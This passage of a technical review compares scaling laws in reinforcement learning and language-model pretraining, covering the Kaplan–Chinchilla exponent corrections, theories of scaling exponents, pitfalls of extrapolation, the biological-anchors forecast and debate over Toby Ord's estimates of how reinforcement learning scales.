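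It would fail long before that because performance saturates. Only the runs with 20 million parameters lasted long enough to level off, and sigmoids fitted to them had ceilings between 12% and 47% on a broader set of puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. Shen and colleagues describe their straight line as a local approximation, and the theory of Cheng, Huang and colleagues also implies that it is one.

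### What pretraining and curricula do to exploration

A chess puzzle resembles the corridor with a reward at the far end, because one wrong move ends the attempt with no reward. Suppose the solution has four moves and the model has a 20% chance of finding each. It solves the puzzle 0.16% of the time, and a group of eight attempts contains a success only 1.3% of the time. If better pretraining raises the chance per move to 50%, the model solves the puzzle 6% of the time and 40% of groups contain a success. This fits the finding that reinforcement learning did little to improve weakly pretrained models.

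Even after pretraining, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of moves, since each additional move multiplies it by the probability of finding that move. Reinforcement learning can raise that probability. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made the model more likely to choose wrong moves it already preferred. The models learned to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

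ScaleLogic has a milder exploration problem. A model that guesses is right a quarter of the time at any depth, so 90% of groups of eight guesses contain at least one success. As in multi-catch, the reward rate hardly falls as the task grows, but training also rewards whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. Shallow puzzles give a more useful signal because the model can already solve some of them by reasoning. With the curriculum, models began to write long chains of reasoning after a similar number of training steps at every depth. Models trained on only the deepest puzzles kept writing short answers for much longer before their accuracy rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that shallow puzzles help the model learn patterns it can extend, but they haven't tested this explanation.

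The exponent of 2.36 for training on only the deepest puzzles may therefore depend on the multiple-choice format. If the model had to write the conclusion itself, it might never earn a reward on deep puzzles, and training time might no longer follow a power law. The model might then need a curriculum to learn at all.

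## How language-model pretraining compares

Measured scaling exponents depend on the algorithm, the range of the fit and how computation is counted, both in reinforcement learning and in language modeling. The best-known dispute about language-model scaling, over how fast a network should grow with its training budget, took about four years to settle. It arose mostly from differences in how researchers counted computation and tuned their training runs.

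### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best network size grows as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues found about $C^{0.50}$. For a hundredfold increase in compute, Kaplan's exponent implies a network 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much text, while Hoffmann's implies about a tenfold increase in both. Developers relied on Kaplan's rule to size GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the results differed because Kaplan's runs did not match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run.

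Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with over 900 training runs on networks of 5 to 901 million parameters. They imitated Kaplan's setup on two collections of web text and then corrected it step by step:

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
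| Counting the final layer's computation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small networks | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matching learning-rate decay to each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw fit gave 0.88, which an adjustment for batch size then lowered.)

Kaplan's count of computation left out the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token. The omission understates the computation by about 10% for the larger networks and 90% for the smallest, which tilts the fitted line. Kaplan also used a warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, of about 1.6 billion tokens for every network, so small networks needed extra text to get through it. Hoffmann's explanation, the decay schedule, changed the exponent by only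 0.03.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put most of the blame on the counting of parameters. Kaplan had excluded the embeddings, which encode the vocabulary and word positions. Pearce and Song relate the total $N_T$ to the remaining parameters $N$ by

$$N_T = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

Embeddings make up 83% of all parameters at $N$ = 1 million and about 5% at 1 billion. When Pearce and Song converted Hoffmann's law to Kaplan's way of counting parameters, it was no longer a power law, but a straight line fitted over Kaplan's range of sizes had a slope of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny networks, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

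The two studies weigh the sources of error differently, but both support an exponent near 0.5. Before any correction, Porian's straight-line fits explained at least 99.8% of the variance in the best network size. Their slopes were still wrong because the errors changed smoothly with size, so a close fit could not reveal them.

### Errors in the Chinchilla fit

Hoffmann's fit had errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of its data points from a published figure and refitted the formula $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$. The original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print also inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

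The corrected fit raises the floor $E$ from 1.69 to 1.82, $\beta$ from 0.28 to 0.37, and the exponent for the best network size from about 0.46 to 0.51. The original formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, which agrees with their other two methods. They also reported far too little uncertainty. Their interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, would have required about 600,000 training runs. These corrections do not change the practical advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it holds under various changes to the analysis.

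The isoFLOP method, which Zheng and colleagues borrowed for Starpilot and Craftax, is biased because the loss at a fixed budget does not follow an exact parabola, as Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the fitted minimum is off by a constant factor, which changes the coefficient but not the exponent. If the tested sizes are also off-centre by an amount that grows with the budget, the error grows under extrapolation. On data from Meta's Llama 3 models, the parabolas overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the formula. At a budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, that mistake would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million.

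Forecasts of the loss itself are less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that fit at least as well as the standard procedure's. At 300 times the largest training budget, the alternatives' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

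The choice of formula also matters. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's formulas, and at the largest current budgets its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) would abandon the two-variable formula because a small neural network predicted their losses better. They also found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent less than half its correct value.

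### Predicting the training settings

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tested predictions for the learning rate and batch size in 2024. According to Zheng and colleagues, it treated all settings within 0.25% of the lowest loss as near-optimal, fitted power laws to them, and checked the predictions at larger scales. Zheng and colleagues adapted this procedure for A2C by using resampling, because return varies too unevenly for a fixed threshold.

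Other studies broadly support laws of this kind but disagree on the details. Porian and colleagues' laws roughly match DeepSeek's, but clear trends appeared only after they adjusted a setting that controls how long the optimiser averages past gradients. *Predictable Scale* (2025) found that the best batch size depends mainly on the amount of data, and the best learning rate on both data and network size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that network size also has a weak effect on the best batch size. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit, its predictions missed the best learning rate by 37% on average and the best batch size by 22%. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, the predicted learning rate changed substantially with the text used to measure the loss.

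### Predictable loss, unpredictable scores

Lower loss doesn't guarantee steady progress on the particular tasks users care about. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss by a simple formula. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

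The experimental setup can change the shape of the curve. Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices and differed in other details. The text used to measure loss can also reverse a comparison between training datasets. On CoQA, a question-answering test, one dataset looked better than another when researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they used code.

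*Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss tracks capability closely when the pretraining data stay the same, even if the architecture changes. This is compatible with Lourie's result, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores even if the curve relating score to loss contains a jump.

Return in a video game is a task score, so it should be compared with a language model's benchmark score rather than its cross-entropy loss. Reinforcement learning looks much less unusual when compared this way.

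### A supervised counterpart of problem size

Theorists have proposed the intrinsic dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which it varies, as an equivalent of size for English text. Photographs of one object on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because only the angle changes.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive an exponent from this number. Suppose a network approximates a smooth function of $d$ variables by dividing their range into $N$ small cubes, with a fixed number of parameters for each. The side of a cube is $s = N^{-1/d}$. If the approximation is a flat value in each cube, its error is proportional to $s$. If it is a sloping plane, as in networks built from piecewise linear units, the error is proportional to $s^2$. Squaring that error gives

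$$L \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

and cross-entropy above its floor behaves in the same way. To halve this loss, the network needs $2^{d/4}$ times as many parameters: twice as many at $d = 4$ and 1,024 times as many at $d = 40$. A power law in network size therefore goes together with exponential growth in the dimension, much as Elo in Hex rises steadily with compute while the compute for perfect play grows exponentially with board size.

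Tasks whose loss is a sum over independent parts are an exception. A network can learn each part separately, so $d$ becomes the dimension of the largest part. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this experimentally. Multi-catch has a similar structure, which helps explain why adding boards did not make it exponentially harder.

The theory works best on artificial data. Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 input features. They estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained network's last hidden layer, and it matched $4/\alpha$ almost exactly, where $\alpha$ is the measured exponent for network size. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) also traces the exponents to intrinsic dimension when network or dataset size limits how finely the model can resolve the data.

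The evidence for language is mixed. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) prove bounds for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The exponents are $2/(2+d)$ for data and $2/d$ for network size. They use 2 instead of 4 because they assume a less smooth function. In models with 125 million parameters trained on three datasets, the data exponents were within 0.02 of the predictions, but the predictions for network size were less accurate.

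Sharma and Kaplan's own test on language models was further off. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of 53, but they measured at least 90. They treat $4/d$ as a lower limit on the exponent, so this result doesn't refute their theory, and they suggest that the network may mix several kinds of structure, inflating the measurement. Hoffmann's larger exponent implies a dimension of only about 12, which widens the gap. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the $2/d$ version and calculates dimensions of 26.3 from Kaplan's exponent and 5.7 from Hoffmann's. The implied dimension still varies too much with the fit and the assumed smoothness to be a usable measure of how hard language is.

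Other theories explain the exponents without it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from how far back a model can use its context. Correlations between tokens $n$ places apart weaken as $n^{-\beta}$, and the sampling noise in $P$ tokens of training text is about $P^{-1/2}$, so the model can detect correlations up to a distance of about $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls as $n^{-\gamma}$ with the length of the context, the loss above its floor falls as

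$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

(This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann's formula.) Both quantities come from the text, so no parameters are fitted to the scaling curve. The prediction, which covers only the data exponent, closely matched training runs on children's stories and Wikipedia articles.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) explains how a network's width affects its loss. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other, and the resulting loss is inversely proportional to width for almost any data. This implies an exponent of 1, and the measured exponent in public language models was 0.91. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that a match like this doesn't identify the mechanism.

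Barkeshli and colleagues varied the complexity of the data directly, as ScaleLogic does with puzzles. They trained small transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points. The walks have no power-law structure, but the loss still followed power laws. When they trained on progressively simpler versions of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data size stayed near 0.5. So the exponent can depend on task complexity in supervised learning too, but no single theory explains all these results.

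### The two fields side by side

| | Language-model pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Cross-entropy loss | Return, Elo, intrinsic performance, pass rate, or data needed to reach a target |
| Range of compute | Fits up to about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, with Chinchilla at about $6 \times 10^{23}$ | Video games: fits up to $10^{17}$, test at $10^{19}$ (Zheng and colleagues). Language models: up to 100,000 GPU-hours |
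| Exponent of best network size | About 0.50 after corrections; 0.45 to 0.58 in DeepSeek's fits to different text datasets | 0.43 and 0.44 in two video games; 0.40 to 0.80 across the tasks of Hilton and colleagues; 0.49 to 0.63 in board games |
| Spread of coefficients | Best ratio of 11 to 22 tokens per parameter on two web collections (Porian and colleagues) | About 2,000-fold in compute between MNIST and Dota 2; 14-fold in compute per frame between Starpilot and Craftax |
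| Learning rate | Depends on network size, data or both; published laws differ | Nearly constant for A2C; falls with the UTD ratio in robotics; rises with the square root of batch size for language models |
| Error on held-out runs | Learning rate 37%, batch size 22% (*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*); 18 of 46 task scores predictable (Lourie and colleagues) | Network size 3% and 31% at ten times the compute; 80 Elo at 100 times; data needed in robotics, 18% |
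| Problem size | Usually fixed; theory suggests an exponent of about $4/d$ | Roughly linear in multi-catch; depth to the power 1.05 to 2.60 in ScaleLogic; sevenfold compute per row in Hex; exponential for random exploration in Deep Sea |

The errors in the table measure different things. A 37% error in the learning rate may reduce performance only slightly. A difference of 80 Elo between two agents is small, but it corresponds to more than a factor of two in compute.

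### Where the differences come from

Much of the apparent irregularity of reinforcement learning comes from how performance is measured. Zheng and colleagues made much better forecasts from the same agents when they used Elo instead of return, and language models also look irregular when they are measured by benchmark scores instead of loss. However, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo only ranks agents within a group, so a developer who needs to know whether a robot will finish its task still has to predict the return.

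The exponents for network size more likely differ because little work has gone into measuring them. Porian and colleagues moved the exponent from 0.86 to 0.52 on a single dataset by changing how they counted compute and tuned training, and that range is almost as wide as the one Hilton and colleagues report across all their tasks. This makes it more plausible that careful measurement would give about 0.5 everywhere, as Hilton and colleagues thought possible. But results from supervised learning don't yet support a universal value. Czech and colleagues list published exponents from 0.36 for a model of mixed images and text to 0.78 for one of proteins, though some of these may contain the same kinds of error.

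At least five studies have re-examined the Kaplan and Hoffmann results. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a later survey simply repeated one of the doubtful figures from Jones's paper on Hex. The largest test of a fitted law in video games used about 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. More runs and independent refits would probably narrow the range of exponents.

The wider spread of coefficients in reinforcement learning may partly reflect how much its tasks differ. Two collections of English web text are nearly the same task, whereas labelling digits and playing Dota 2 have almost nothing in common. It would be fairer to compare the spread across games with the spread across text, proteins and audio. Some of the gap may still be specific to reinforcement learning, because Hilton and colleagues found that, outside MNIST, the best network for a given compute budget was consistently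 smaller than in generative modelling, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

Reinforcement-learning agents generate their own training data, and this causes the differences from language-model pretraining that a better measure or more careful fitting can't remove. Random exploration in Deep Sea takes exponentially long however the experimenter measures the results. Schaul and colleagues provide the cleanest control, since their plateaus disappeared once the training data no longer depended on the agent's own policy. Self-generated data may also explain the reversal in Craftax.

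Learning from rewards also causes problems when the data are fixed. In offline experiments by Park, Frans and colleagues, errors appeared to build up from one estimate to the next. Language-model pretraining avoids this problem because it doesn't train a network on its own predictions.

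## Extrapolating from small experiments to large systems

Developers can't afford many runs on the tasks they care about most, so they fit scaling laws on cheaper tasks. A law from a constructed task carries over to a larger system only if that system follows the same formula and the same difficulty limits learning in both. The experimenter also has to retune the training settings at each size, train enough copies to average out random variation, and test the formula on at least one larger run not used in the fit.

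### When the formula or the bottleneck changes

The constants in a law can change within a single training run. Hilton and colleagues fitted their law separately to the early, middle and late periods of training on MNIST. The exponent for experience was much lower in the first two periods, especially at short horizons. A researcher who stopped early would therefore have underestimated how fast the best network size grows with compute. Networks reached the compute-efficient frontier only in the late period, and at long horizons the largest ones still had not reached it.

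A change of bottleneck is harder to detect. Suppose a task of size $n$ takes $1{,}000{,}000\,n + 2^n$ steps to learn, where the first term is the time needed to learn from rewards and the second is the time needed to find them. At $n = 16$ the second term adds only 0.4%, so experiments up to that size would give an almost perfectly straight line. At $n = 25$ the second term is larger than the first, and at $n = 40$ it is about 27,000 times as large. The reversal in Craftax was a milder case, where a change in what the agents were learning briefly changed which network was best.

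Training settings can imitate a change in the task. Hilton and colleagues used an automatic search to find a good batch size for each stage of training in Starpilot's easy mode, and summarised the result as

$$B = \max\left(256,\ \frac{E^{0.84}}{80}\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of interactions so far. The batch grows from 256 at the start to about 117,000 after 200 million interactions. The same schedule worked in other games and in both difficulty modes. The researchers' usual fixed batch size had been larger for hard modes, but only because they had tuned it on longer runs, so what looked like an effect of difficulty was an effect of run length. On MNIST the schedule needed a different starting value, and starting too low sometimes caused instability from which training never recovered.

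The choice of size measure can also create a false difference between scaling results. When Hilton and colleagues deepened their Procgen networks instead of widening them, the best network seemed to have far fewer parameters. Their parameter counts left out the final layer, which would have made up 16% to 90% of the parameters but at most 2% of the computation. The results for depth and width were much more similar when they measured size in operations per forward pass.

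### Two curves through the same points

Jones found that the compute needed for perfect play in Hex grows about sevenfold with each added row. A researcher who had tested only the smallest and largest boards, with sides of 3 and 9, could have fitted a power law with an exponent of 10.6 equally well. The table compares the two curves, with the compute for the 3×3 board set to 1:

| Side of board | Sevenfold per row | Power law | Exponential divided by power law |
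|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 49 | 228 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 2,401 | 8,140 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 118,000 | 118,000 | 1 |
| 11 | 5.8 million | 0.99 million | 5.8 |
| 13 | 280 million | 5.9 million | 48 |
| 19 | $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{8}$ | 100,000 |

The curves are easy to distinguish using intermediate board sizes. If measured compute typically varies between runs by a factor of 1.5, then with one run each at sides 3, 6 and 9, the middle point lies about three standard errors from the power law through the other two.

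The range of sizes matters more than the number of runs. If the researcher could test only sides 3, 4 and 5, a power law through the end points would miss the middle one by just 28%, and detecting that gap at two standard errors would take about 16 runs per size. At side 19, the same power law would be off by a factor of 26 million.

### How many runs are enough

Reinforcement-learning studies often use few runs. Hilton and colleagues trained three copies of each network on Procgen and 20 on MNIST, but only one on Dota 2, so nobody knows how much the Dota 2 exponent would vary between runs. They also picked Procgen games with relatively steady learning curves, so their fits are cleaner than they would be for a typical game.

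An experiment might use seven problem sizes, each double the last, as in multi-catch from 2 to 128 boards, with three runs per size. If runs vary by the same typical factor of 1.5, the fitted exponent has a 95% margin of about ±0.13. If the power law is correct, extending it to problems 100 times larger adds an error of up to a factor of 1.8 from the exponent alone. That is accurate enough to plan a budget, but not to rank two algorithms whose exponents differ by 0.1.

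The calculation assumes that the runs scatter evenly around an average, but some training runs fail. If one run in five gets stuck, an experimenter who trains three copies has a 51% chance of seeing no failures. Tuning also introduces bias. If an experimenter tries 50 equally good settings twice each and picks the one with the best average score, that score will overstate the setting's true performance by, on average, about 1.6 times the standard deviation of a single run. Evaluating the chosen setting using only new runs removes this bias.

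Fitting also involves judgement. Hilton and colleagues smooth their learning curves, drop the earliest data and check whether the fitting program has returned a meaningless solution. If it has, they rerun it, restrict the constants or include more data. These steps are sensible, but they make a close fit weaker evidence than a correct forecast.

Zheng and colleagues have made the strongest forecasts so far, extrapolating to 100 times the fitted compute, compared with twice the fitted compute for Khatri and colleagues. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes predicting the learning curve as a poorly kept secret among developers that academics find hard to copy, partly because they lack stable training setups.

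### Testbeds that leave a difficulty out

Constructed tasks tend to be easy in some way that real tasks are not. Most of the simulated robots earn a reward at every step, and the digits in the MNIST task don't depend on the agent's earlier choices. Multi-catch mixes quickly, meaning that the current state soon becomes almost useless for predicting later ones. A missed ball affects the board for only about 20 steps, whereas a bad opening in chess can hurt a player for the rest of the game. Modayil and Abbas list fast mixing among the limitations of their experiments.

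A testbed, however, is meant to isolate one factor. Modayil and Abbas wanted to know whether regular scaling with problem size could occur in any setting, and one clear case is enough to show that it can. Isolation also makes causes easier to identify. If learning time rises when only the number of inputs changes, that number is responsible. Dota 2 and MNIST differ in so many ways that the 2,000-fold gap between them has no single explanation.

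This is a good defence of the testbeds, but it doesn't justify combining their results. A law for the number of inputs and a law for the horizon would together predict the training time of a task that is large in both respects only if the two effects multiplied. In ScaleLogic, the effect of a puzzle's depth depended on the logic it used. Doubling the depth multiplied training time by 2.1 in the simplest logic and by 6.1 in the richest. An experimenter can check for such interactions by varying two factors together. In multi-catch, one could double the number of boards, then the delay before the reward, then both. If each change alone doubled the learning time and the two together multiplied it by ten instead of four, neither law would be safe to use by itself.

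An older objection is that even a perfect scaling law for a game may predict little about other tasks. Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, written in early 2023, warned of a "games effect", in which researchers improve methods for closed environments without getting closer to open-ended goals. It argued that the central problems were environments, generalisation and exploration, not scaling. Reinforcement learning has since moved well beyond games by starting from pretrained language models. Much of this success comes from pretraining, which makes exploration easier, so it supports the view that exploration had been holding the field back.

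### Horizon length in the biological-anchors forecast

The longest extrapolation to use these laws is a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model (TAI stands for transformative AI), using the human brain as a guide to the model's size. The main version of the estimate is

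$$\text{training FLOPs} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

- $F$ is the model's computation per subjective second, the time in which a person would do the same amount of thinking. Cotra's central value is $10^{16}$ FLOPs.
- $P$ is the number of parameters, with a central value of about $3 \times 10^{14}$.
- $K P^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points that a model of this size needs, according to a fitted scaling law.
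- $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds that each data point takes.

Epoch AI, a research group, describes the effective horizon as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. One token may be enough for predicting text, while a business strategy might take years to judge. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same name for a different measure.

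A task's effective horizon can differ from its length. A customer-service call lasts several minutes, but Cotra expected its effective horizon to be much shorter, because most of the training would go into producing sensible English, which the trainer can judge sentence by sentence. The horizon could be far longer for a transformative model, which might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years. Cotra considered every value from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Varying it moves the median estimate from about $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOPs.

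Hilton and colleagues concluded that their horizon law for MNIST (a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon) "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis, because compute would grow in proportion to the horizon once the horizon was long enough, while the exponent would stay the same. They said it was unclear whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough to make the constant negligible.

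Cotra defined the effective horizon $H$ so that data requirements grow in proportion to it, and the definition also covers sparse and noisy rewards. The proportionality is therefore partly a matter of definition, and the hard part is finding the right $H$ for a given task. On MNIST, a horizon 128 times longer raised compute only about 2.6-fold, so using the number of steps as $H$ would have overestimated the increase almost 50-fold. Other features, such as sparse rewards, could instead push compute above such an estimate, and Hilton and colleagues note that they might also change the exponent.

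Uncertainty in the exponent matters even more in such a long extrapolation. With the exponent for wider networks in Starpilot's easy mode (0.65), going from a million parameters to Cotra's $3 \times 10^{14}$ multiplies the required compute by about $10^{13}$. With the exponent for deeper networks (0.51), the multiplier is $4 \times 10^{16}$. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, even though both exponents were measured on the same game.

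Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, attributes the late date of Cotra's forecast, around the 2050s, mainly to its assumption about algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Together with faster growth in hardware and spending, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Putting the measured rates into a 2023 update of the model moves its forecast from 2043 to 2030.

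The retrospective also argues that the horizon mattered little, because the short and long estimates roughly cancel out in the average and the whole model spans twelve orders of magnitude. The cancellation is a sound reason for the central forecast, but the model's span is not a sound reason, because the horizon accounts for seven of the twelve orders. Crossing seven orders takes more than 12 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and almost seven years at 10.7-fold growth.

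Its case against a horizon of seconds is also weak. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that models could already do tasks that take people hours. METR measures the length of tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of each data point during training. Language models learn mostly from single tokens and can still do tasks that take people hours, which suggests that long tasks do not always require equally long data points.

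### The training curves that developers have published

Developers of reasoning models have published a few curves, with little detail. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute, which is used for reasoning while the model answers. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers. In 2025, OpenAI included a curve for both o1 and o3 in its launch of o3, and xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

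The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used these graphs in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) to argue that further gains from reinforcement learning would require very large increases in compute. In the o1 graphs, 100 times more inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. The training line is roughly half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord's rule of thumb is that 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute gives the same gain as 100 times more inference compute. In the o3 graph, 10,000 times more training compute raises accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

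The rounding somewhat exaggerates how much more training is needed. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times more training, and the o3 graph implies about 7,400 times. Ord also compared how many tokens models need to reach the same score. On some benchmarks, o3 needs only a third as many as o1, which fits the rule, since o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker support because Ord used the rule itself to infer how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received.

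Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. He cites Jones and Epoch AI for the claim that 100 times more training improves performance roughly as much as 1,000 times more inference. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six instead of three, which makes a millionfold increase. He calculates that an increase of that size, starting from Grok 4, would require five years of the world's electricity.

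Ord's estimate is fragile because each step compounds any error in the one before. In Jones's fitted formula for Hex, 100 times more training is worth only about 250 times more search, not 1,000. Using 250 in the same calculation gives a 63,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, one-sixteenth of Ord's estimate. It is also doubtful that a trade-off measured in a board game applies to language models.

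The argument about cost is more secure. When reinforcement learning was a tiny share of training cost, increasing it tenfold hardly affected the total. Once it equals pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later tenfold increases multiply it by almost ten. Ord first wrote that another tenfold increase would end cheap scaling. In his November preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allows for a further increase of 10 or 100 times.

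### Replies to Ord

Part of Ord's explanation was that reinforcement learning extracts less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining. A commenter on the forum version, *How well does RL scale?*, pointed out that a constant disadvantage can't change a slope. If performance is $b\log_{10} C$ for one method and the other wastes all but a ten-thousandth of its compute, the second gets

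$$b\log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = b\log_{10} C - 4b$$

which is a parallel line further down. Ord accepted this, and the two worked out an alternative. During the training of DeepSeek's R1, the average solution grew steadily from about 500 tokens to 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of solutions written so far, compute rises with the square of that number. A hundredfold budget then pays for only ten times as many solutions, which halves the slope. Controlling the length of solutions would avoid part of the loss.

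The commenter guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining does for the same improvement, whereas Ord's factor is 3. Under the commenter's guess, matching the gain from one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, rather than the million times implied by Ord's factor.

Another commenter objected that reinforcement learning also raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. An older model given 100 times longer to think can't always match a newer one, so training compute and inference compute are not interchangeable. Ord replied that this was close to his own point. Reinforcement learning, he argued, helps mostly by letting models make use of longer reasoning, which users have to pay for every time.

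Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that harder tasks often require more steps, but disputes how long the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, for a third of the price. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, although cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in reasoning costs disappears in about one and a half to two years, but anyone who always wants the best model still pays for longer reasoning.

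Epoch AI also considers the data behind the 10,000-fold figure too limited. It notes that Khatri and colleagues' best method improved more than twice as steeply as an ordinary version of GRPO, though at far smaller scale. If o1's training curve had been twice as steep, 100 times more training would have improved performance about as much as 100 times more inference, and Ord's gap would have disappeared. Epoch AI's complaint that the axes lacked numbers is weaker, because Ord's preprint includes a version of the o1 graphs with relative values marked, and these values confirm the hundredfold range.

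### What the 2026 results support

Later experiments support the general shape of Ord's curves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over part of a run, and Shen and colleagues found the same in chess. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying compute by roughly the same factor. Khatri and colleagues measured a ceiling on performance for a fixed model and set of problems. This is less favourable than Ord's line, because beyond some point more training brings almost no improvement.

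In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, larger models gained more from the same increase in training. In chess, models with more pretraining also gained more. These results do not support a single rate of improvement for all models. A slope estimated from o1 and o3 therefore describes those models and methods, and a developer who also enlarges the model or improves the algorithm can expect a different slope.

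One commenter in the forum discussion argued that if reinforcement learning and pretraining improve performance at different rates, the best share of compute for one of them should shrink toward zero as budgets grow. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget over the range they studied. This gives no sign that reinforcement learning becomes a poor use of compute, but the experiments used small chess models, and the result may not hold for systems like GPT-5.

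In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter from January 2026, Kourabi and Patel attribute major recent gains to more reinforcement-learning compute. Models improved a great deal during 2026, but this doesn't refute Ord, who expected another jump or two and thought most of the benefit would come through longer reasoning. Testing his estimate would require successive models' scores at a fixed number of tokens and the amount of reinforcement-learning compute used to train each model. Developers usually keep the compute figures confidential.
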